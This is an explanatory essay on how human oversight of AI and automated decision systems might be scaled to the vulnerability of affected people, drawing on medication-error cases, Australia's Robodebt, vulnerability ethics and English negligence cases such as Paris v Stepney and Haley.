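# Scaling the oversight of AI systems to the vulnerability of the people affected

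## Duty of care, human oversight and the question of who bears an error

Human oversight of an AI system means the arrangements by which people monitor the system and can correct, override or stop it. Hospitals, police forces and welfare offices use it where software recommends or makes decisions about people, and each must decide how much checking is enough. One approach is to base the amount of checking on the task, so that medical software gets more than a film recommender. Another is to base it on who bears the mistakes. Some of these people are vulnerable, meaning that in the given situation an error is more likely to harm them, would harm them more severely, or is one they cannot detect, contest or escape. Law, medicine and AI regulation have each only partly answered whether oversight should be stricter for vulnerable people, and in what respects.

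Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to recommend medicine doses, and a pharmacist reviews its recommendations. A healthy adult often takes a standard dose, a small error may do little harm, and the patient can ask why today's tablet looks different. A newborn's dose depends on weight and on how mature the kidneys and liver are. Staff may have to dilute an adult preparation to get that dose, and the baby is less able to tolerate a mistake. *Voluntary Neonatal Medication Incident Reporting*, an analysis of error reports from a single centre, adds that these patients cannot detect an error themselves. A review that is sufficient for the adult may therefore not be sufficient for the newborn.

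*Weight-based medication errors in children*, a report by the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), which investigated patient-safety incidents, describes a similar case at an English hospital in March 2020, involving ordinary prescribing software rather than AI. The hospital trust had used electronic prescribing on adult wards for eight years and had introduced it on a children's ward ten months earlier. A doctor worked out that a four-year-old girl weighing 15.2 kg needed 1,500 units of a blood thinner twice a day. The software filled in the contents of the adult syringe, 15,000 units, and the doctor forgot to change the figure. A specialist pharmacist approved the order. Two nurses checked each injection, and several of them remarked on the size of the dose, but an on-screen comment, "as per discussion with haematology", reassured them. The girl received ten times the intended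 dose on five occasions over one weekend, and a scan then showed a new bleed in her brain. The error was caught by a nurse who noticed an unfamiliar box in the medicine cupboard while preparing a drug for another child.

Her case was extreme, but dangerous errors seem to be more common with children. Kaushal, Bates and colleagues (2001), in *Medication errors and adverse drug events in pediatric inpatients*, reviewed 10,778 medication orders for 1,120 children and found errors in 5.7% of them. Errors with the potential to injure were three times as frequent as in an earlier study of adults, while the rate of preventable injuries was about the same. The comparison of injury rates is based on only five injuries, so it is weak evidence that hospitals were protecting children as well as adults.

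AI tools now give dosing advice to anyone who asks. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested six widely available chatbots in the summer of 2025 on three cases of kidney failure, in a 25-year-old, an 11-year-old and a two-year-old. On average, the recommended antibiotic doses matched the published literature 63% of the time, ranging from 28% to 94% by chatbot, and a user who repeated a question could get a very different dose. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and the cases differed in too many ways to show that the chatbots did worse on children. But the adult's case and the toddler's went through the same chat window, and any extra checking of the toddler's dose had to come from the person reading the answer.

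### What a negligence claim requires

When an error injures someone, the usual legal claim is negligence. In *Mustapha v. Culligan*, according to UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia reference site, the Supreme Court of Canada required the claimant to prove four things: a duty of care, conduct that fell below the standard of care, damage, and a link in fact and in law between the conduct and the damage. Other common-law countries use much the same list.

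A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure certain other people. Whether it exists depends on the relationship between the parties. A hospital clearly owes this duty to its patients, so in the dosing example it owes one to both the adult and the newborn. The standard of care is the level of care that is reasonable in the circumstances, and conduct below it is a breach. How much the hospital must do to meet that standard may differ between the two patients, since a quick look at the order could be reasonable for one and careless for the other. When people speak of a "higher duty of care" towards children or the sick, they usually mean a higher standard of care.

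To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that it is not too remote from the breach for the law to hold the defendant responsible. A patient's fragility makes her easier to injure, but it can also make the first point harder to prove, as the girl's case shows. She had already had strokes and bleeding in the brain before the overdose. HSIB concluded that the error contributed to the new bleed, but HSIB investigates without assigning blame, and a court would have had to separate the effect of the drug from the effect of her illness.

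Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay when a defective product injures someone, even if it took every possible precaution. According to *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (Xu, 2026), the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, while many US states still treat software ambiguously.

### Three forms of human oversight

Liability applies after an injury, while oversight is supposed to prevent the injury or at least keep it from happening again. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, offers a working definition in which at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. The last condition is easy to overlook. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm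 to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group was watching, but it had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Human oversight usually takes one of three forms, and a hospital could apply any of them to its dosing tool. A pharmacist could approve each dose before it reaches the patient, an arrangement engineers and regulators call a human "in the loop". Doses could go out by default while a pharmacist monitors them on a screen and steps in when something looks wrong (a human "on the loop"). Or a safety committee could review the month's figures rather than individual doses (a human "over the loop"). Usage of these terms varies, and the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI call the third form "human-in-command".

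*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the vague loop metaphor with the causal question of whether the system produces a decision if the person does nothing. If it does not, the person is a gate. If it does, the person is a switch, able to redirect a process that would otherwise continue. By this test a mandatory signature is a gate even when the signer barely reads the page. The distinction matters for the newborn because it determines what happens when the pharmacist is absent. If the pharmacist is a gate, the baby gets no dose, which is dangerous if an antibiotic is urgently needed. With the pharmacist as a switch, the baby gets whatever dose the tool recommended.

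Baum and Laux ask whether periodic review can correct a decision before it takes effect. A weekly audit of doses already given comes too late for that week's patients, though it can change the next week's settings. Reviewers can also notice a pattern and act on a whole group, which a pharmacist checking a single order cannot do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a radiology example in which a radiologist overrides individual wrong readings, a clinical safety officer looks for trends across many of them, and a governance committee can restrict the AI to certain patient groups. Similarly, a hospital that found its dosing tool unreliable for babies could withdraw it from the neonatal ward and keep it everywhere else.

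Each form of oversight has drawbacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest and slowest form, liable to become rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring is more efficient but depends on vigilance, which fades over time, and aggregate review can handle any volume but detects harm to individuals late. (How well human reviewers catch errors is a large empirical question.) The book recommends layering the forms according to the stakes, with case-by-case approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect a vulnerable population. It also notes that nobody can approve every action when an AI agent plans and acts across a long task, so a rule that always requires human approval for vulnerable people may rule out some uses of agents altogether.

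In a checklist for organisations that use automated decisions, EDPS (2026) similarly recommends oversight proportionate to the risk to individuals and society, with more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk is high and lighter ones where it is low. This general rule does not mention vulnerability. The level of oversight then depends largely on whose risk the organisation measures, because the average risk across all patients can be low even when the risk to a newborn is not.

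### The buyer, the user and the person harmed

Baum and Laux take the terms "provider" and "deployer" from the EU's AI Act. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer uses it under its own authority. In the dosing example, a software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The doctor who types in the patient's weight is the user. The pharmacist is the reviewer, whose job is to check the outputs and who can change them. The newborn is the affected person, a term that covers anyone who bears the consequences of an output, whether or not they use the system.

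A hospital that buys a dosing tool can compare prices, and a doctor who uses it can complain about a clumsy screen, but the baby who gets the dose has no say in the purchase, and the parents may not know that software proposed the dose. The EDPS notes that people subject to automated decisions are not always aware of it. A suspect whose risk score a police officer reads is in much the same position. Market pressure does little to protect people who are not the customer, and for a long time the law did little either. Until the 1910s, an injured American consumer often could not sue a manufacturer in negligence without having a contract with it, a requirement that courts have since dropped.

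When one organisation provides a system and another deploys it, there can also be risks that neither takes responsibility for. In the dalteparin case, a software manufacturer told HSIB that a hospital using adult protocols on children would be expected to say so in a safety case, a document that sets out why a system is safe in a particular setting, and then to control the risk itself. HSIB found no evidence that the hospital had done this. Labels often give deployers little information. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined the 952 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration listed as of November 2024. About 60% of the labels did not mention age, and only 4.4% of the devices were labelled specifically for patients aged 0 to 17. Another 102 devices had labels that covered all ages in general terms, but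 none of these listed a registered clinical trial that would show whether children had taken part in the testing.

Hospitals also modify the AI systems they buy, and Xu raises the possibility that a hospital that adds its own prompts or retrains a model on local data takes on some of the provider's legal responsibility. By contrast, a parent who asks a chatbot about a baby's fever is the user, and there may be no deployer between the parent and the provider and no one to review the answer.

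### Two kinds of error, three things to adjust

Many AI systems classify cases, for example by whether a dose is dangerous or a patient has a disease. A false positive flags a case the system should have left alone, and a false negative misses one it should have flagged. If a dosing tool flags a correct dose, the patient waits and the staff learn to distrust alarms. If it misses a tenfold overdose, the patient gets the overdose. Designers can usually make one error rarer and the other more common by changing the threshold for flagging a case, and the better threshold depends partly on who the patient is.

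A threshold that suits adults may not suit children. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Hua, Heller and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect an enlarged heart on adult chest X-rays, set each model's threshold on adult images, and then tested the models on healthy children aged ten and under. The younger the child, the more often the models wrongly detected an enlarged heart. Correcting for differences in image contrast did not eliminate these errors. Because the children were all healthy, the experiment measured only false positives, not how many sick children such models would miss. The likely cause of the errors is the training data, since children made up just under 1% of patients across the public imaging datasets that gave enough information on age.

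A deployer that wants to protect the newborn better than the adult can adjust three settings. The first is oversight intensity, which covers how many outputs a reviewer sees, how thoroughly the reviewer checks them, and whether the review happens before or after they take effect. The second is the reviewer's qualifications, such as whether the hospital requires a pharmacist with paediatric training. The third is the acceptable residual error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong and still take effect after review. A hospital might tolerate a rate for adults that it would refuse for babies.

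The settings affect each other. Paediatric pharmacists are scarce, so a rule that only they may review orders can mean that fewer orders are reviewed or that orders wait. The hospital in the dalteparin case had no ward pharmacists at weekends, and one of its specialist pharmacists told HSIB that on a weekday the error would probably have been discovered by the next morning. A very strict error limit can also keep a useful tool from children altogether, and Zapotoczny and colleagues find that the benefits of medical AI already go largely to adults.

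Stricter oversight doesn't guarantee much either. The girl's ward had strict checks on paper, with a specialist paediatric pharmacist approving the order and two nurses checking every injection. But HSIB found that staff had no explicit rule about whether they were checking that the prepared medicine matched the prescription or verifying that the prescription itself was right. On at least two occasions, nurses went further than matching, looked the drug up in the children's formulary and saw that the dose was far too high. They gave it anyway because the screen showed that a pharmacist had approved it and seemed to show that haematology had too.

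## What makes a person vulnerable and why it may call for more care

Institutions that want to protect vulnerable people have usually started with a list of vulnerable groups. The Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of principles for research on human subjects, listed racial minorities, the poor, the very sick and people living in institutions. A list is easy to apply, and a hospital could quickly write one for its dosing tool. But *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) reports two opposite complaints about such lists. Some critics find them too narrow because they reduce vulnerability to an inability to give informed consent, and better consent forms do not protect anyone from a dangerous study. Others find them too broad because they have grown to include nearly everyone.

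The Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna would replace the labels with layers of vulnerability. In the Just Emergencies podcast episode *Vulnerability as Layers* (2021), she says that being a woman does not in itself make anyone vulnerable, but a woman acquires a layer of vulnerability if she has an unwanted pregnancy and cannot legally end it, as in Argentina at the time. People can have several layers and can lose one when their circumstances change. Each layer is a disposition that does no harm until something triggers it. Health workers in the Covid pandemic, for example, were educated and employed, but a lack of protective equipment triggered their vulnerability to infection. Some layers also cascade, meaning that they lead to others. Luna wants policymakers to rank layers by harm and probability, remove or reduce the worst, and help people protect themselves.

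In HSIB's case, a four-year-old girl received ten times her intended dose of blood thinner. Her low weight was one layer of her vulnerability, and the trigger was software that filled in the contents of an adult syringe. Under Luna's approach, the hospital would change that software setting before requiring another signature.

Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013), in *Vulnerability*, classify vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people, and it varies with age, health and disability. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. For example, a flood may displace an insured family in a rich country for a few weeks but ruin a family in a poor one. Abuse, injustice or badly designed help creates a type of situational vulnerability they call pathogenic, as when a carer abuses a disabled person who relies on that care. They also distinguish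 potential vulnerability from vulnerability that needs action now.

Luna admires this work but rejects the taxonomy, arguing that contexts change too much for fixed types. A more practical problem for someone overseeing an AI system is that the types describe where a vulnerability came from, not how much checking it calls for.

### Four components, and one person who has only some of them

An overseer needs facts about the affected person that bear on the decision. Four seem useful: how likely a harmful error is, how much the person would lose, whether they could notice and contest the error in time, and how far they depend on the decision-maker. People are often vulnerable in some of these ways but not others, as two Australian welfare programmes show. Both programmes automated decisions about poor people on a very large scale, though neither needed advanced AI.

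The government ran the first programme, known as Robodebt, from 2016 to 2020 to recover overpaid benefits. It raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, according to *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026), a lecture by a legal scholar who helped to rule the scheme unlawful as a tribunal member. The other programme, the Targeted Compliance Framework, penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. It begins by suspending their payments, and pays the money back once they comply. In one quarter, 194,670 of the 641,135 people subject to the rules had a payment suspended.

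A healthy, well-educated woman of 35 may have no savings and live on an unemployment payment below the poverty line. Under Robodebt, her chance of suffering an error depended more on her pattern of work than on her poverty, because the system used a person's average fortnightly income in place of what they had earned in each fortnight. If she earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, her average would be A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count that as income while she was claiming, and would bill her for benefits she was entitled to. If she had been out of work all year, the average would have been zero and the calculation correct. Government data showed that fewer than one in ten clients had the steady income that the method assumed.

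Her loss depends on her savings. If the compliance system wrongly suspends her payment and repays it three weeks later, she loses nothing on paper. A claimant with A$5,000 in the bank can wait, but this woman may miss her rent. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, said even a short suspension could be "catastrophic" for such people.

She would notice a suspended payment on payday. A false debt is harder to recognise, because the letter looks official and concerns a period she may barely remember. The debt is also hard to contest. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) describe how Robodebt required people to produce documents for income they had earned years before. Carney adds that at one stage the notices deliberately omitted any phone number or email address. Her education would help her with the forms, but not with getting payslips from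 an employer that had closed.

She depends almost entirely on the agency. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's answer can ask a pharmacist, but she cannot take her claim to a different welfare office.

A retired man with early dementia and a comfortable private pension on top of a small state benefit would also count as vulnerable on most lists, but he needs different things from the agency than she does. Suspending his benefit would do him little harm, but he might not notice for months. She needs someone to check the suspension before it takes effect, because a correction three weeks later comes too late. A later check would be enough for him, provided that someone else starts it.

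Three of the components give a rough formula for expected loss, *e* × *u* × *L*, where *e* is the chance of a harmful error, *u* the chance that it goes uncorrected until too late, and *L* the loss. A person for whom all three are double the normal figure faces eight times the normal expected loss, even though no single component looks alarming. Dependence can raise *u* and *L* by removing alternatives. It also matters morally in its own right, because it shows who is in a position to prevent the loss.

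### Reasons to take more care

Most people accept special responsibilities towards their children, friends and clients. In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (1985) argued that these arise because those people are especially vulnerable to what we do, rather than because we took on the responsibilities voluntarily, as the traditional explanation holds. If he is right, we have similar responsibilities to many people to whom we never promised anything. Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* develops this into a general principle. As Rogers and colleagues summarise it, the more Sally's choices can affect Mary's interests, the greater Sally's responsibility to protect those interests. Her responsibility is greatest where she has discretionary control over something that Mary needs and cannot get elsewhere.

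That fairly describes the welfare agency and the woman with no savings. Goodin's principle supports care that increases with vulnerability, and it also determines who must provide it. Under this principle, the agency cannot leave her care to a charity that might help her appeal. The software company whose product suspended her payment also owes her care if it could foresee and prevent the error, even though she has no contract with it.

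The principle is weaker on two points. Goodin holds that it makes no difference how a person came to be vulnerable, so an agency that left the phone number off its letters has the same responsibility as one whose clients are merely hard to reach. The philosopher Eva Kittay objects that how the person became vulnerable does matter, and the Robodebt case supports her objection. An institution that made its own errors hard to contest has an extra reason to look for them, and probably owes compensation as well as care. The principle is also harder to apply when the interests of two vulnerable people conflict. Software that screens reports of child abuse can miss a child in danger or wrongly flag a family with little power to contest the decision. More careful review may reduce both errors, but a lower threshold for flagging protects the child by raising the risk of wrongly flagging the family,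 and the agency has a duty to both under Goodin's principle.

Philosophers also disagree about whether vulnerability creates a duty or only draws attention to one. The bioethicist Samia Hurst takes the second view, and Mackenzie and colleagues find it more plausible, though they do not argue for it. On this view, the woman's claim on the agency rests on her need for food and shelter. In practice, this means an overseer who calls someone vulnerable should be able to name the harm in question.

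A separate argument comes from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit or loss matters more, morally, the worse off the person who receives it. This goes further than the ordinary observation that A$400 means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Suppose the loss is measured in well-being, so that it already takes account of what the money meant to each of them. A prioritarian still gives the poor person's loss more weight. In symbols, the value of an outcome is the sum of *g*(*w*) over everyone, where *w* is a person's well-being and *g* is a function that rises ever more slowly. A loss of size *d* then costs *g*(*w*) − *g*(*w* − *d*), and this grows as *w* falls. (How steep *g* should be is a question for setting error rates.)

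The bioethicist Dan Brock, whose work Rogers and colleagues discuss, gives two reasons to prioritize the worse-off in public health. The first is that resources directed to them bring greater relative improvements in health, which is partly an argument from efficiency. He also argues from justice that people whose health suffers because of poverty or a lack of education that is itself unjust have a prior claim over people who were simply unlucky. Rogers and colleagues point out that voluntary and involuntary causes are hard to distinguish.

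Priority for the worse off is a good reason for a welfare agency to assign its scarce reviewers to the payments of its poorest clients. It works less well on a hospital ward because, taken alone, it would mean the pharmacist should check the doses of a baby from a poor family more closely than those of a baby from a rich family, even if both were equally likely to be harmed and the harm would be equally severe. The likelihood and severity of harm are enough to justify checking newborns' doses more closely than adults'.

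### One standard for everyone

One objection is that institutions owe everyone the same standard. A healthy adult killed by a dosing error has lost as much as a frail one, and the adult's family would not accept that the hospital had been saving its attention for others. How strong this objection is depends on what the hospital is supposed to keep equal. If it gives every drug order the same two-minute check, newborns face a higher risk of injury than adults, so giving everyone the same low risk means checking newborns' orders more. Someone who believes in equal protection can therefore accept unequal checking. The dispute is over whether to go further and make vulnerable people safer than everyone else, and justifying that requires Goodin's argument or the prioritarian one.

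The legal theorist Martha Fineman makes a more radical objection, to singling people out at all. In *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality*, Fineman (2017) describes vulnerability as universal and constant, though it takes different forms in different lives. She has also criticised talk of "vulnerable populations" for linking vulnerability to victimhood and pathology. In *The Vulnerable Subject*, Fineman (2008) therefore focuses on the institutions through which a society manages the vulnerabilities its members share. For automated decisions, her view suggests building protections that cover everyone, without first identifying who is especially vulnerable.

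The compliance framework is a good example in support of Fineman's view. The law had changed to require officials to weigh all of a person's circumstances before imposing certain penalties, but in 2025 the Ombudsman found that nobody had programmed the change into the system. A separate fault started a 28-day deadline too early, which put an estimated 310,000 people at risk of losing their payments. Correcting both faults would have protected everyone, including the woman with no savings, without anyone having to find out that she had none. Such general protection is particularly attractive when the decision-maker cannot tell who is vulnerable, as a chatbot usually cannot.

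The idea that everyone is vulnerable is much less helpful when the protection is scarce, as a specialist paediatric pharmacist's time is. Rogers and colleagues similarly object that it does not explain what we owe to people who are more vulnerable than most. It is reasonable to give everyone the safeguards that are easy to provide, such as a correct deadline and a phone number that someone answers, and to ration the scarce ones by the four components.

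### When protection takes away choices

Protective measures can also treat people as less capable of running their lives than they are. In 2007 an inquiry into the sexual abuse of children in remote Aboriginal communities in Australia's Northern Territory stressed that local control over any response was important. The federal government instead declared an emergency, suspended parts of the Racial Discrimination Act and restricted where Aboriginal families could spend their welfare payments. Some communities welcomed some of the measures, but an official review found "intense hurt and anger" and said that resistance had made the measures less effective. Rogers and colleagues call the episode an example of pathogenic vulnerability, because the measures exposed the communities to new legal sanctions and intrusion with little evidence that this protected the children.

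The families in that case lost control over their own money. Closer human oversight of an AI system normally constrains the institution, and a claimant gives up nothing when a second official checks the decision to suspend her payment, so the worry about autonomy is weaker here than in much of welfare policy, though it remains. To give her extra protection, the agency may have to collect information about her debts or health, which it could later use against her. A careful review can delay a payment or a medicine. An institution may also decide it is safest to leave a group out altogether. *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research* describes exclusion as a frequent default once researchers classify a group as vulnerable. Excluded groups then have less evidence behind their treatment. AI developers face a similar gap because public medical imaging data includes very few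 children.

Mackenzie and colleagues conclude that protection should support people's autonomy wherever possible. They criticise Fineman for setting autonomy and vulnerability against each other. The criticism seems overstated, since Fineman also describes autonomy, in *The Vulnerable Subject and the Responsive State*, as something a society must cultivate. Fineman and her critics would presumably all favour a clear explanation of automated decisions and an easy way to appeal them. Those measures help the woman with no savings, who can use them, but do almost nothing for a newborn in hospital, who needs somebody else to catch the error.

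### Whether the word still guides anything

Some critics think the term "vulnerability" is now used too broadly to be useful. Transformative Private Law's *Vulnerability*, an essay on digital regulation, counts 25 mentions of it in the EU's AI Act and finds little overall logic connecting them. The essay argues that using the word this way alludes to harm without telling anyone what to do about it. Research ethicists have had longer to define the term, but *Vulnerability in research ethics*, a systematic review of guidelines and policy documents, concludes that a single comprehensive definition seems out of reach. *Vulnerability* (Carney, 2018), an earlier article on Australian social security, considers the concept valuable for analysing how welfare systems treat people but too ill-defined to write into legislation. It also cites Shelley Bielefeld's warning that powerful interests can use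 the label to justify more surveillance of the people it describes.

The usual reply is to treat vulnerability as a matter of degree that depends on the particular situation, as in Luna's layers. Some field evidence supports this. For *Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19*, researchers in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam first asked local informants which groups were vulnerable. They named some groups at risk from the virus, such as people with weak immune systems, and others at risk from its economic effects, such as wage workers. When the researchers then studied people's own accounts, they found overlapping vulnerabilities that these groups did not capture. An overseer who asks what a person is vulnerable to would at least avoid giving a wage worker protection designed for someone with a weak immune system.

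This answers the charge that the word means nothing, but it does not fully answer Carney's doubt about legislation. Luna says that ranking layers requires thinking through each situation, which is difficult, and no agency will do that for 194,670 suspensions in a quarter. A rule for automated decisions has to use facts that the agency already holds or can easily obtain, and it will be cruder than Luna would like. A rule such as "Review the decision before suspending a payment that is a household's only income" would miss some people who need help and include some who do not. But an official can apply it, and a claimant can show that the agency broke it.

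## How negligence law adjusts care to the person at risk

Negligence law requires a defendant to take reasonable care in the circumstances. It has no list of vulnerable groups, but judges count a claimant's vulnerability among the circumstances if the defendant knew about it or should have foreseen it. Much of the English law on this point comes from two cases about accidents, one to a mechanic in a council garage and the other to a blind man walking to his bus.

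### A mechanic with one good eye

Edward Paris was practically blind in his left eye from a wartime injury when Stepney council, in London, hired him as a garage hand in 1942, but the council did not know this. In 1946 a medical officer reported that his disability made him unfit to join the staff pension scheme, and in May 1947 the council gave him two weeks' notice. Two days before the notice expired, he was dismantling a vehicle and struck a bolt with a steel hammer. A piece of metal flew into his right eye and destroyed its sight. The council issued goggles to welders and tool-grinders but not to mechanics.

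In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide whether the council owed Paris, who had one bad eye, goggles even if it did not owe them to his colleagues. The trial judge had found that it did and awarded him £5,250. The Court of Appeal had reversed that decision because the bad eye did not make an accident more likely. In its view, more care was required only when an injury was more likely, not when it would be more serious. The Lords rejected that distinction and, by three votes to two, restored the finding of negligence.

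Lord Simonds, dissenting, agreed that an employer owes a duty to each worker individually and that the gravity of the possible injury counts, but he objected that the trial judge had not first considered how serious the risk was. The council's cleansing officer had testified that in 37 years of visiting repair shops he had never seen a mechanic wear goggles for this work. Another witness had not worn them even when he ran his own business, and Paris said that working without them had become natural. Simonds concluded that employers did not generally have to provide goggles for such work, and he would have dismissed the claim.

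That evidence has a weakness because it concerned the habits of mechanics in general, most of whom would still have had one good eye after an accident. A hospital would have the same problem if it defended using an AI dosing tool on newborns by saying that other hospitals used it the same way, when those hospitals used it mainly on adults.

### The Hand formula

The American judge Learned Hand had expressed similar reasoning as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Under the formula, a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss it would cause.

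Suppose, with invented figures, that goggles cost £2 per worker per year, including the nuisance of wearing them. Each year, a mechanic has a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing his right eye to a splinter. Losing one eye counts as £1,000 and total blindness as £5,000.

| Worker (invented figures) | *B* | *P* | *L* | *P* × *L* | Goggles owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good eyes | £2 | 1 in 2,000 | £1,000 | £0.50 | No |
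| Right eye only | £2 | 1 in 2,000 | £5,000 | £2.50 | Yes |
| Right eye only, accident ten times rarer | £2 | 1 in 20,000 | £5,000 | £0.25 | No |

Only *L* changes between the first two rows. (The two-eyed man could also lose his left eye, but that would raise his expected loss to £1, still less than the cost of the goggles.) The third row is roughly Lord Simonds's position. He accepted the higher *L* and thought the judge had neglected *P*.

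The right-hand side of the formula is again the expected loss, *e* × *u* × *L*. Here *P* is *e* × *u*, the chance of a harmful error that nobody corrects in time. The formula has no term for how much the person depends on the decision-maker.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, and human review catches only some errors, so the more exact test compares *B* with the amount by which the precaution would reduce *P* × *L*. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a pharmacist's review costs £2 per order and catches 60% of the harmful errors, which occur once in 10,000 orders. If such an error costs an adult £5,000 and a newborn £100,000, review reduces the expected loss by 30p for the adult's order and £6 for the newborn's. The hospital must therefore review only the newborn's order, although it owes both patients the same reasonable care.

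### Blind people on the pavement

Unlike Stepney council, which knew about Paris's eye, the London Electricity Board knew nothing about Haley, the man who fell at its trench. Haley was a blind telephonist in south-east London who regularly walked about a hundred yards alone with his stick, crossed the main road with help and took a bus to work. One morning the board's workmen were digging up the pavement. Nobody had told them how to fence their work, according to Casebriefsco's *Haley v. London Electricity Board*. They put out notice boards and laid a punner, a long-handled tool, across the pavement with one end propped on the railings. Haley's stick missed the handle, he tripped, and the fall left him deaf.

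The barrier was adequate for people who could see it. The board argued that it owed care only to able-bodied pedestrians, and that any wider duty would force it to guard against every conceivable infirmity, according to CaseMine's summary of *Haley v London Electricity Board*. Two courts agreed with the board, but the House of Lords unanimously disagreed in its July 1964 decision, which was published in the law reports in 1965.

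The Lords relied partly on statistics. *The Right to Live in the World* (1966), by the blind legal scholar Jacobus tenBroek, reports that there were 7,321 registered blind people in the London area and 107,000 in Great Britain, about 1 in 500 people. Lord Reid added that Londoners were used to meeting blind people walking alone with white sticks, who must live somewhere and had probably left home unaccompanied. The board therefore had to expect them. It could also have protected them cheaply, because the Post Office already put light fences about two feet high around its excavations, and Haley had always been able to detect them.

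Haley's blindness mainly affected *P*, since the punner was much more likely to trip him than to trip a sighted person. But the board did not know who would come along, so its *P* was the chance that a blind person would pass multiplied by the chance that he would trip. If a blind person had been very unlikely to pass, the board might have won. The Lords distinguished blindness from rare susceptibilities that nobody could be expected to anticipate.

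Courts had disagreed about this for decades. Scottish judges in *M'Kibbin v Glasgow Corporation* (1920) had treated the streets as open to people with poor sight or hearing. But in 1955, the Supreme Court of North Carolina held that a city did not have to mark a drop at the edge of unfinished roadworks because it was "plainly visible" in daylight. The injured man was blind and had a trained guide dog, and the court held that he had been negligent himself.

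TenBroek welcomed the result in *Haley* but called it a "partial and grudging" adaptation of the law. In *The Right to Live in the World* he complained that the Lords recognised only that blind people were already on the streets, and did not adopt a policy that they should be able to use them. The complaint exposes a weakness in a standard based on foreseeability. If a street is so dangerous that blind people stay at home, fewer of them will pass a trench, and the case for a fence gets weaker. Similarly, a provider whose speech software fails for people with a stammer may find few of them among its users and conclude that it need not plan for them.

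### Fragile victims and children

Neither case depended on the eggshell-skull rule, under which a careless defendant must pay for the whole of an injury even if an ordinary person would have escaped with a bruise. That rule applies only after the claimant has proved a breach, and it increases the damages, not the care required beforehand. If a cyclist hits a pedestrian who has an unusually thin skull and dies, the cyclist is liable for the death if he was careless, even though he could not have known about the skull, but owes nothing if he was riding with reasonable care.

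In 1962 an English court applied the rule to a worker whose lip was burned by molten metal because his employer had not shielded him properly. The burn triggered cancer in tissue already prone to it, and the employer had to pay damages for his death. The rule may still encourage precautions indirectly. A company whose software affects a great many people will sooner or later injure a fragile one, so a careless error will cost it more on average than injuring a healthy adult would.

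The law requires more care toward children. In *Haley*, the Lords quoted an earlier Scottish appeal, *Glasgow Corporation v Taylor* (1922), for the principle that care must be proportionate to the disability of the people foreseeably exposed to the danger. In *Taylor*, a seven-year-old boy in a public garden died after eating poisonous berries that an adult would probably have left alone.

An occupier of land may owe care even to a child who is trespassing. In 1965 a six-year-old who had been playing on open land at Mitcham, near London, got through a broken fence onto an electrified railway line and was severely injured. At the time, an occupier owed a trespasser little more than not to hurt him deliberately or recklessly. The House of Lords abandoned that rule in *British Railways Board v. Herrington* (1972) and found for the boy against the board, which had known about the broken fence.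 Lord Reid thought that a large organisation with ample staff might have to do more than an occupier with little money.

The law protects children less as they get older. In 1983 the House of Lords rejected a claim by a fifteen-year-old girl who had climbed through a gap in a fence and been hit by a train. The lower court had found that she knew the risks and took a chance. Courts also judge a child's own carelessness by the care they would expect from a child of that age, so a company can less easily blame a child than an adult for ignoring a warning.

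The obvious software parallel to a fence with a known hole is an age limit that the provider knows children get around. Lawsuits over chatbots now raise questions of this sort. *Herrington* concerned land and would not decide them, but it suggests that an age limit is a poor defence for a company that knows children get around it.

### Knowledge, and risks that an adult accepts

An employer must allow for an employee's weakness if it knows or ought to know about it. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could lower the care it owed by never asking questions. A hospital that enters a patient's weight into a dosing tool can hardly claim it did not know the patient was a baby. A chatbot provider may have no evidence of a user's vulnerability except a remark the user made ten minutes earlier, and it is much less clear how much the provider ought to infer from that.

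Knowing that someone is vulnerable can also lead an organisation to exclude them instead of protecting them. Stepney council could have learned about Paris's eye from the same medical report that kept him out of the pension scheme. If a one-eyed mechanic is entitled to extra precautions, an employer can avoid the expense by hiring someone with two eyes. An AI company can similarly avoid the cost of making a product safe for people with epilepsy or depression by excluding them in its terms of use.

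English judges have been unwilling to make employers exclude people for their own good. In *Withers v Perry Chain Co Ltd* (1961), a worker with dermatitis returned to her job when both she and her employer knew of a small risk that it would recur or get worse. The company gave her the driest work it had, but the dermatitis came back. The trial judge found for her, but the Court of Appeal allowed the company's appeal. Lord Justice Devlin said the relationship between employer and employee was not that of schoolmaster and pupil. If the company had been liable, the safe course for any employer would have been to dismiss workers with sensitive skin, most of whom would presumably rather have kept their jobs.

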